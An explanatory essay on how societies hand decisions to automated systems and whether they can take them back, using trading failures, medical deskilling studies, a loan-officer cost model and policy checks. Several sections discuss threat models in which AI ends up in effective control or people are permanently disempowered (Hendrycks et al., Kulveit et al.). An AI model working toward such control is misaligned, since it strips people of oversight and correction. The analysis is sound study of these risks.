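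Pauses for human review contributed to this second stage. Many firms had set their software to stop trading after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. That was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, hardly any buyers were left. The pause at CME worked better because it stopped buyers and sellers together.

The regulators' account is probably incomplete. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to related offences in 2016.

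### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. Its 2012 failure began with an ordinary mistake, which the SEC reconstructed in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

In late July, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders and missed the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that signaled to this program when an order was complete, but had not retested the program.

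Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that worked properly, which made those servers run the old program too.

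In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions and merged with a competitor the following year.

Speed was only part of the problem. If the trades were sent at a steady pace, disconnecting the servers after one minute would have prevented about 98% of them. Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen lagged and did not show the firm's limits, and the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Like Wiener's operator, they had a working off switch but did not know when to use it.

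### Automatic limits

After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, which pause trading after a sharp move. They also tightened the market-wide rules, so that since 2013 a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has normally stopped share trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. The pauses give people time to think, but they are triggered automatically by a formula.

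A circuit breaker responds to prices, so it may do little about a firm whose errors are spread over many stocks. Limits on each firm's orders are better suited to stopping such errors. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to automatically block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply.

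This rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not linked the limit to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average rate, the account would have reached $2 million in less than a second. The SEC concluded that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Human review could therefore have been very useful at Knight while the software was being installed, when there was time for it.

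Compliance remains uneven. In 2025 Britain's financial regulator reviewed the algorithmic trading controls of ten firms and found both good practice and room for improvement, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

### Slowing the race

Limits on orders contain accidents but leave the reward for speed in place. The American exchange IEX tries to reduce that reward by sending incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay helps investors who let IEX tie the price of their order to prices on other exchanges, because IEX's computer receives those prices without the delay and can update the order before a faster trader reaches it. It does not change who wins a race between an order and a cancellation, since both are delayed equally.

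Budish and colleagues proposed a more thorough change, which they call frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. If one firm is faster than another by a time *a*, and each interval lasts *T*, its advantage matters only when news arrives in the last part of the interval, which is a fraction

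*a*/*T*

of the time. With *a* at 100 microseconds and *T* at a tenth of a second, that is one time in a thousand. For the rest of the interval, the market maker in New York can cancel the stale offer before the auction. Even if it fails to, the other firms have to outbid one another, which pushes the price up to about $500.05 and leaves almost nothing to win.

In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, they added that batching should make small flash crashes less likely. Batching would not bring back human traders, since a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to react.

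Major exchanges had not adopted the idea by the time of *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), although some had tested related ones. Trading firms pay exchanges for fast data and for space beside the exchanges' computers, which gives exchanges a reason to hesitate. Orders from servers in such spaces made up a record 43% of share turnover at India's National Stock Exchange in the latest quarter.

Europe appears to be an exception. ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, reports that frequent batch auctions grew from 3.1% of share turnover in 2022 to 7.9% in the last quarter of 2025. But these auctions differ from the original proposal in that they last only milliseconds, start when an order arrives or a match is possible, and often take their prices from the continuous market, where traders still compete on speed.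 Part of the recent growth may come from a new EU cap on trading without published quotes. AFME's *Equity Primary Markets and Trading Report*, from a banking trade association, notes that periodic auctions gained business after the EU began enforcing the cap in October 2025.

The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Its publication *The Taiwan Monthly* explained that other major markets already traded continuously and that the exchange expected the change to improve efficiency and transparency.

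Researchers disagree about the results. Andriy Shkilko and his co-authors found that trading costs rose sharply on the day of the switch and stayed higher. In *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), Citadel Securities, a large market maker with an interest in continuous trading, found narrower spreads and more than twice as many shares on offer at the quoted prices. The switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, which disturbed markets everywhere. Shkilko and his co-authors tried to allow for this by comparing Taiwanese stocks with Korean ones, so their result deserves somewhat more weight.

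### Why trading may not be typical

Regulators and exchanges changed what trading firms compete on and limited the damage from some failures, but none of their rules gave the pricing or placing of orders back to people. This is limited evidence that people cannot reverse a handover, because regulators never seriously tried to return the decisions. Cheaper trading benefited most investors, so few wanted the floor traders back.

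Trading also suited machines unusually well. One share in a company is the same as another, and everything a market maker needs to quote a price can arrive as data. A lender, by contrast, may need to know something about a borrower that no database contains. Speed also matters far less in lending, since a borrower will seldom go elsewhere over an hour's wait, and that is enough time for a person to read the file.

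Other features made trading easier to control than most industries. Knight's owners learned of their mistake within the hour and paid for it themselves, whereas an employer whose software rejects good applicants may never find out. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades after the Flash Crash, but a missile strike can't be undone. A regulator can also pause a whole market with one rule, because share trading passes through a limited number of exchanges and brokers, while hiring has no central exchange.

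## How dependence forms and when it can be undone

Trading shows that a handover can last. The premise about dependence is stronger, namely that people become unable to take their decisions back. Writers on the subject use "dependence" for at least three different situations.

A bank may rely on lending software by choice, because the software is cheaper than its officers, who could still do the work. Or it may have lost the capacity to work without the software, because its officers have left or are out of practice. Or it may be entangled, meaning that other organisations have arranged their work around the software and would suffer if it stopped. For example, insurers and investors who expect a decision within seconds might be unable to deal with a lender that takes a week.

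Relying on a machine by choice, as people do with a calculator, is usually harmless. Lost capacity and entanglement are more worrying, because a bank that wants to go back to human decisions might find that it can't. Any of the three can become dependence in the strict sense if going back costs more than the bank can bear.

### What it costs to go back

Suppose a bank handed its lending decisions to software *t* years ago and now wants people to make them again. It has to rebuild its staff, and it then has higher costs than rivals that keep their machines. Let *K* be the cost of recruiting and training a complete new staff, *a* the share of its remaining human capacity that the bank loses each year, *G*(*t*) the yearly loss from using people while rivals use machines, and *T* the number of years that this loss lasts. Going back costs

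*K*[1 − (1 − *a*)ᵗ] + *T* · *G*(*t*).

The cost of rebuilding grows with time but never exceeds *K*, because a bank can't lose more officers than it had. The loss to rivals has no such limit. It grows for as long as machines improve faster than people do, and it continues indefinitely if the rivals don't go back to using people.

In the loan example, an officer cost the bank $80 per application and software with a 6% error rate cost $60.50. Suppose the bank handles 200,000 applications a year, which would take 50 officers. Recruiting and training each one costs $60,000, so *K* is $3 million, and the bank loses a fifth of its remaining capacity each year. The supplier keeps improving the software.

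| Years since the handover | Software's error rate | Rebuilding the staff (once) | Extra cost of using people (every year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | $0.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 5 | 5% | $2.0 million | $5.9 million |
| 15 | 3% | $2.9 million | $9.9 million |

After fifteen years the bank has lost almost all its officers, yet replacing them would cost less than four months of the extra expense of using officers instead of the software. Going back is expensive mainly because the software has become so much better. The bank largely still could go back but doesn't want to, at least until the yearly loss from using officers is large enough to ruin it.

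Lost capacity matters more when the bank has no time to plan. If the supplier fails or a court bans the software, a bank without officers must train new officers before it can approve any loans. Nine months without lending could cost far more than $3 million.

Capacity can also disappear without anyone losing a skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of AI in medical diagnosis, including a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women. AI support cut the scan-reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If hospitals reduced their staff to match, returning to screening without AI would give the remaining radiologists nearly 80% more to read. Hospitals would also miss about 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women that AI-supported screening finds.

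### The drift argument

One of the best-known accounts of how dependence might form is by Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine Wired (Joy, 2000). One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and thought he had to confront it.

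Kaczynski began by supposing that machines could do everything better than people. He thought people would "drift into a position of such dependence" that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. People would let machines make more decisions because the results were better, while society grew more complex. Eventually nobody would be able to make the necessary decisions intelligently, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

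Competition plays no part in this passage. The argument relies only on machines getting better results, so it would also apply to a monopolist or a world government. Better results explain why people would start to rely on machines, but not why everyone would lose the ability to decide, since a society that gained so much would have the resources to keep some people in practice.

Competition helps to fill that gap. If the bank in the example kept its 50 officers in reserve, their wages would cost $6 million a year, more than the software saves in the first year. Until it needed the officers, the bank would be at a disadvantage to banks that kept no reserve.

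Kaczynski also considered that people might keep control of the machines, in which case he expected a tiny elite to hold that control and everyone else to be superfluous. Joy told the computer designer Danny Hillis about his own worries, including Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He is probably right, but that offers little comfort here, because Kaczynski described a gradual change that people get used to.

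### Evidence on fading skill

The most discussed evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres then used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

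Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The fall of six percentage points is large compared with the benefit of the software, which raised detection by about eight points on average in 20 randomised trials.

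Other causes could explain part of the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The doctors may have been busier. The study counted 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, with and without AI, even though it left out the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

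A Norwegian trial then tested what happens when AI is taken away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
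|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues note an important difference from the Polish study, whose doctors were still using the software on other days. They suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

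The Norwegian result is not conclusive either. Two of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group also gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues make the same criticism of a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

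If skill returns with practice, going back to working without the machine would be easier than one might expect from the number of doctors who are out of practice. Such a recovery would also be evidence against the model mentioned at the beginning, in which an organisation's adaptation to a machine can only increase.

Automation may erode some skills more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Skill at making decisions may therefore fade faster than skill at carrying them out, and decision-making is the part that people hand over to machines.

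### Skills that nobody learns

People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already has, from "never-skilling", in which AI does the work a beginner would have learned from. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which people learn mistakes from the machine. An experienced doctor who is out of practice may recover a skill in weeks, but one who never learned it would have to learn it for the first time. The Norwegian trial can't show how serious never-skilling is, because even its less experienced doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies.

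Beginners often learn on the simple cases that machines take over first. A bank might let software decide on small loans and have people decide whether to rescue failing companies. But the officers who make the rescue decisions probably learned by judging hundreds of small loans. When they retire, the bank may have nobody trained to make the decisions it meant to leave to people, or to review the software's.

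Expectations can have the same effect before any machine arrives. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a bank expects software to take over lending within ten years, it has little reason to train young loan officers, and young people have little reason to choose the career. If officers work for 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, a bank that stops training new ones will lose a third of its officers in ten years, even if the software turns out to work poorly. The shortage then makes software more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues support this mechanism with reasoning rather than data, so its size is unknown.

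### Unable to stop, or unable to steer

Even a full staff of skilled people may be unable to take over from machines if the machines have made the work too fast for them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that once AI-managed operations set the pace, firms need still more AI to keep up. In their account, the systems first write e-mails, later supervise departments and finally run supply chains that no person could manage. Securities trading already partly works this way, but only because a market maker's rivals use machines too. If the whole exchange slowed to human speed, floor traders could do the job again.

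Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the next stage "irreversible entanglement". Essential infrastructure and markets come to rely on AI so heavily that removing it risks collapse, and people lose the skills needed to take over. Switching AI off would therefore do more and more damage. Armed forces can't give up AI either, because a force without it would be outmatched. They write that this series of sensible decisions ends with AIs in effective control.

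Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison is apt, but it also shows a gap in their argument. A country can't do without electricity, yet its government can still close coal plants, cap prices and replace the company that runs the grid. People depend on the grid without being governed by it. Hendrycks and colleagues give little explanation of why people who can't stop a system would also be unable to steer it.

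*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how AI might lead to several kinds of permanent catastrophe, including "permanent human disempowerment". By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over the future and permanently lose every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. People can keep their influence without supervising every action, as long as they can shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

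Their notation separates how much influence people have from how likely they are to keep or recover it. *H* runs from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that people avoid losing their influence permanently, given that some hazardous process is under way. If a city lets software run its traffic lights with no human involvement but could replace the supplier next year, *H* is low for traffic but *Q* is high. Another city still has engineers who make every decision, but it has closed the only school that trains them and signed away its right to change suppliers. *H* is high there, but *Q* may be low. Someone who looked only at who makes decisions today would judge the second city safer.

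Sienicki and Sienicki offer *H* as conceptual shorthand and give no way to measure it. They also say that a claim of permanence needs evidence that recovery would remain unavailable, because a long delay alone does not prove it. That rule is sensible for deciding whether people have lost control for good, but poor for deciding when to act, because by the time anyone could show that recovery was impossible, it would be too late.

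### Economy, culture and state

*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't explain why people who can't stop the machines would also lose the power to steer them. Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest explanation. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed, but it would disappear if machines did the work.

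American workers receive about 60% of national income as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms make what people want largely because people earn money by working and then spend it. If AI did most of the work, less of the money would go to workers, and firms would produce more for whoever received it instead. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing.

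The argument about culture is the most speculative. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, so one that destroyed its own community tended to disappear with it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that limit to weaken if AI systems can create and spread ideas without people. They also expect people who avoid AI to be at a disadvantage once much conversation and entertainment passes through it.

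States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, which restrains even dictators. Automating the police and army removes that restraint. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they do not need tax revenue from them. Elections could continue in an automated state, but politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Voters and politicians would then have formal control but little effective control.

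Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another, because influence can run in any direction. Governments regulate industries, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both public policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government supports citizens who have lost their wages, it protects their incomes but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

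Taking decisions back from machines in one system often depends on another system. Citizens would need a law to make every bank return to human officers, and to get that law they would need politicians who listen to them and enough reliable information to agree on what is wrong. If AI has also made politicians less responsive and reliable information scarcer, the change in banking will be harder to reverse.

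People don't always lose political influence once a state stops needing their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has a large oil income and is still a healthy democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Institutions can evidently outlast the economic need that helped to create them. But in both cases other people still do the work and staff the government, so neither shows what would happen if machines did both.

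### Klarna and other reversals

The Swedish payments company Klarna is a well-known example of a firm that seemed to change its mind. In February 2024 it said its AI chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to cut the workforce to 2,000 from a peak of 5,000. According to Finextra, the workforce had already fallen to 3,800 because the company did not replace people who left.

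In May 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that the company wanted customers always to be able to talk to a person. Many news reports took this as proof that the automation had failed. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reported that Siemiatkowski disagreed, saying AI was getting more of the customer service work, not less. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* called the change a significant reversal but added that the company still expected its workforce to shrink. Klarna seems to have added a human option to a service that machines mostly ran, without giving the work back to people.

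Klarna could do this cheaply because it had lost little capacity. It had outsourced its customer service, and by Siemiatkowski's account a few thousand human agents were still working for it through other companies. He hoped to replace them with people who would log in from home, in what he called an "Uber-type of setup". New agents can learn such work in weeks, and little more than a year had passed since the chatbot's launch. Klarna also had a commercial reason to offer human agents, because it thought customers valued them, whereas market pressure usually favours automation.

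Zhou's hospital at Stanford reversed its adoption more completely. Its doctors tried polyp-detection software for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not continue using the software. They still knew how to work unaided, and the hospital gave up no measurable benefit.

Klarna and the hospital show that a handover need not be permanent for a single organisation, at least in the first year or so. But they brought people back, or kept them, where the machine offered too little advantage. The argument is about giving up a machine that is clearly cheaper and better while rivals keep theirs, and neither organisation did that. In terms of the formula, the two cases show that rebuilding can be cheap, but they provide almost no evidence about the loss to rivals.

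A single firm can return to human decision-makers more easily than a whole economy can. Suppose 100 banks each need 50 loan officers, or 5,000 in all. If one bank wants to return to people while the others still employ them, it needs to hire only about 1% of the officers working elsewhere. If every bank dismissed its officers long ago and all want them back, there are no working officers to hire. With enough teachers to train 500 new officers a year, filling all the positions would take ten years.

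If the banks acted together, however, none would be at a disadvantage, because all would have the same higher costs. Most of those costs would fall on borrowers. They would total $990 million a year for the 100 banks, based on the table's figures for the fifteenth year. That is a real loss, but no bank would be driven out of business by competitors that had kept their software, unless borrowers could turn to lenders abroad.

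A single firm that goes back to human workers can hire them easily, but it may not survive against competitors that still use machines. If the whole economy went back together, firms would not face that competition, but there might be nobody left to do the work. Klarna could hire customer service staff because plenty of people still did that work for other companies. Whether a later reversal is possible depends on how many people still do the work anywhere, and that number can fall a long way before any single firm has trouble hiring.

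## Is the handover unavoidable, and what could check it?

If every bank went back to human loan officers at once, none would lose business to the others. But the banks would have to agree to this, or someone would have to make them. The argument's last premise is that neither will happen, because no firm or state can stop the process alone and joint attempts fail. Some writers go further and think the outcome is settled whatever anyone chooses.

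### The river and the stream

In February 1964 U.S. News & World Report asked Robert Fano, an MIT engineer directing the construction of a very large shared computer system, about halting computer technology before it was too late. Fano said this was like trying to keep a river from reaching the sea. People could build dams and waterworks to control the flow, but if they tried to stop it they would be "swamped by the water". In the same issue, Wiener called what had been done "irrevocable". He said that people, like Adam and Eve after eating the fruit, could do little except go ahead with what they now knew.

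Sixty years later, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, made a more sweeping claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say they think physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the main course of civilisation, including the full automation of work. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers may delay but that will still reach the valley floor.

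Their evidence comes from the history of invention. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, several people often arrive at it independently. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Isolated societies converge too: when Cortés reached Mexico, he found cities on rectangular grids, irrigated fields and a professional army, although the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years.

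Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held some technologies back, but they think those cases differ from AI. The United States could restrict nuclear power, they argue, because it had "readily available substitutes that work about as well for nearly as cheap". Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so in their view a ban that has lasted one generation is weak evidence. AI, they argue, offers large and quick advantages in almost every kind of work. They also expect machines that only assist people to lose to machines that replace them, because even a better vacuum cleaner needs someone to push it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms by themselves.

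This evidence explains well why someone will build a machine, but it explains much less about who will use it and for what. For example, only nine states have nuclear weapons, although many others could probably build them. South Africa built some and then dismantled them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

Their test for when restraint works also gives a less gloomy answer for some decisions. A loan officer can substitute for lending software, and in the running example the officer costs the bank $80 per application, compared with $60.50 for the software. That gap may be small enough for a society to insist on loan officers if it wants to. The claim that the handover is inevitable becomes more persuasive as the software improves.

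### Having a machine and using it

Wiener made the same distinction in his interview. He thought nobody could make computers unavailable again, but he called using them "a decision which we have to make one way or another". He said people had held back before and did not have to use a new weapon as soon as they had made it.

Drago (2025) replies to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He rejects total determinism and argues that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. The title refers to the Calvinist doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved.

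Historians of technology have described employers who chose machines for reasons other than cost. The political theorist Langdon Winner retold one case in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory. They made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled men could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled moulders who led the union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time he had broken the union.

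David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) describes two ways engineers could automate machine tools after the Second World War. In one, the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements as he made the first part by hand, then repeated them. In the other, numerical control, engineers in an office wrote the instructions. Noble argued that managers and the US Air Force favoured numerical control partly because it took decisions away from the shop floor. Numerical control could also cut complicated aircraft parts that a machinist could hardly have made by hand, so it may have won partly on merit.

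These cases show that employers had a choice, but not that they could have kept choosing the more expensive option if the difference in cost had been large. McCormick could afford an expensive machine for three years because he expected to gain from it later. A bank that keeps its loan officers on principle has no such gain to expect.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson place the choice earlier, when inventors decide what to build. In *Power and Progress* (2023) they argue that technology can either replace workers or make them more useful, and that the direction depends on who has the power to set it. They want governments to change taxes, fund research into tools that help workers, and give workers more say. These policies could change which products a bank finds on the market, but they would matter less once any supplier sold software that did without the bank officer and cost far less.

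Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, deny that handing decisions to machines is inevitable. They write that it would be "a result of collective human decisions", whether a society gave a machine control of tax policy all at once or separate groups each delegated a little more. But they also expect companies with more autonomous systems to make more profit, and say the danger may be too small for any single party to worry about. The handover could therefore be like a traffic jam, which results from human decisions but which no single driver can end. Their argument shows that nothing outside human choice forces the handover, but it leaves open whether people can coordinate their choices.

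They rightly point out that nobody has to settle the philosophical question first, since a person can campaign for a ban on some use of AI and meanwhile work to reduce the harm in case the campaign fails.

### What a check has to change

A check on the handover can either change the owner's costs, so that a person becomes worth employing, or change what rivals do, so that an owner who keeps people no longer loses business. Liability and taxes work mainly by changing costs, although they also affect every rival under the same law. Legal bans and agreements work mainly by changing what rivals do.

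The table applies two checks to the loan example and gives the bank's cost per application. The first check makes the bank pay the $1,500 that each error costs someone outside the bank. The second is a $20 tax on every decision software makes, with or without a reviewer. The lower rows assume the software's error rate has fallen from 6% to 3%, while the officer's is still 5%.

| | Officer | Software alone | Software and reviewer |
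|---|---|---|---|
| 6% errors, no check | $80.00 | $60.50 | $65.50 |
| 6% errors, full liability | $155.00 | $150.50 | $148.00 |
| 6% errors, $20 tax | $80.00 | $80.50 | $85.50 |
| 3% errors, no check | $80.00 | $30.50 | $46.02 |
| 3% errors, full liability | $155.00 | $75.50 | $99.30 |
| 3% errors, $20 tax | $80.00 | $50.50 | $66.02 |

At first both checks work. Liability makes the bank keep a reviewer, and the tax makes it keep the officer, though by a margin of only 50 cents. Once the software has improved, the bank prefers software alone under either check. A check that works through costs therefore only delays the handover unless it becomes stronger as machines get better.

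### Decisions reserved to people by law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the Court of Justice applied to SCHUFA's credit scores, has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018, with wide exceptions. A bank may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, applicants can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result.

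Human review on request costs little. If 2% of applicants ask for it and each review takes an officer half an hour, the bank pays an average of 60 cents more per application, and the handover still saves almost $19 per application. The people who ask have usually been refused and may know why the refusal was wrong, so these reviews could be more useful than routine ones. But people who don't know that software made a mistake have no reason to ask.

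Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that judge people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Suppliers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, notice the temptation to rely on them too much, and override or stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, but neither article requires a person to approve each loan.

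The oversight rules were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

A rule like this applies to every bank in the EU, so it changes what a bank's rivals do too. It is less good at ensuring that people have effective control over the decisions. Suppose the law requires someone to look at every application. A one-minute glance that catches no errors would comply, and it would cost the bank $4 less per application than the ten-minute review, even after counting the cost of the errors the review would have caught. In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies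 require, and that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable.

Regulators could test the reviewers as well as require them. They might slip applications with known errors into a bank's queue and count how many the reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did when it showed its testers dangerous commands. If a bank had to reach a minimum score, it could no longer save money by rushing its reviewers.

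A law can also reserve for people only the decisions most likely to harm outsiders. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary unless a doctor or another licensed health professional makes the decision. Insurers may still use software to approve care. This keeps most of the saving while leaving people to make the decisions that would hurt the patient if they were wrong. But it also gives insurers a reason to have their professionals sign refusals quickly.

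Chan and colleagues suggest restricting certain kinds of machines instead of certain kinds of decisions. They associate a system's "agency" with how little its operators specify the method, how directly it acts, how strongly it pursues a goal and how far ahead it plans. A society could forbid systems above some threshold of agency in areas such as finance, health care and the military. This might keep a machine from running a whole bank, but it would probably allow ordinary credit software, which plans nothing and follows a fixed procedure. Such software can still take over a decision completely.

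### Liability, taxes and bargaining

Liability works only if enough people claim compensation. In the example, the bank keeps its reviewer only if it expects to pay more than $1,000 per error. Each error costs the outsider $1,500, so more than two thirds of the people harmed would have to win full compensation. If only one in five did, the expected cost would be $300 per error and the bank would drop the reviewer. A court could make up for this by awarding five times the loss, but many applicants would still never learn that the software had wrongly refused them.

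European law covers some of these losses. A revised product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but dropped it in 2025.

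Liability also does nothing to keep people in charge for its own sake, because it penalises errors whoever makes them. When the software makes fewer errors than the officer, full liability widens the software's advantage from $49.50 to $79.50 per application. Anyone who mainly fears bad decisions should welcome that, but keeping people in control of decisions that software makes well requires a different check.

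A tax on automation, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favoured, could discourage the handover directly, but tax systems may now encourage it. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%. If $7.50 of the officer's $30 were tax, abolishing it would cut the software's cost advantage from $19.50 to $12. Removing the bias against labour would therefore slow some handovers even without a tax on automation.

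Taxing machine decisions is harder than taxing wages or equipment, because someone has to determine whether a person or a machine decided. A bank could avoid the tax by calling its software an adviser and having an officer sign. The tax office would then have to answer, for millions of decisions, the question that the Court of Justice faced in the SCHUFA case. A tax on dismissals would be easier to collect, but it would miss every handover in which staff keep their jobs but stop making the decisions.

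Unions can sometimes bind a whole industry. When Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, he hoped organised workers could do what a single honest employer could not. American screenwriters came close to this in 2023, after a 148-day strike. Under their contract, AI output does not count as a writer's work for purposes of credit, and a studio cannot make a writer use AI. Because the contract covers all the major studios, none of them can gain on the others by ignoring it. In Germany, works councils, which represent a company's staff, have a say in guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. Since 2021 the law has explicitly covered guidelines drawn up with AI.

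Union bargaining works best where workers are hard to replace and new firms rarely enter. A new bank that opens without loan officers has none who could strike. Unions also represent the workers who make decisions, not the people affected by them, so a union might reasonably accept good redundancy pay in exchange for letting software decide.

### The remedies in "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit and colleagues propose combining several of these checks, because they expect economies, cultures and states to drift away from human influence at the same time. They would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue progressively. Some of the money would pay people to keep taking part in important sectors. In the loan example, this subsidy would have to be at least $19.50 per application to make the officer competitive today, and at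 least $49.50 once the software's error rate was 3%.

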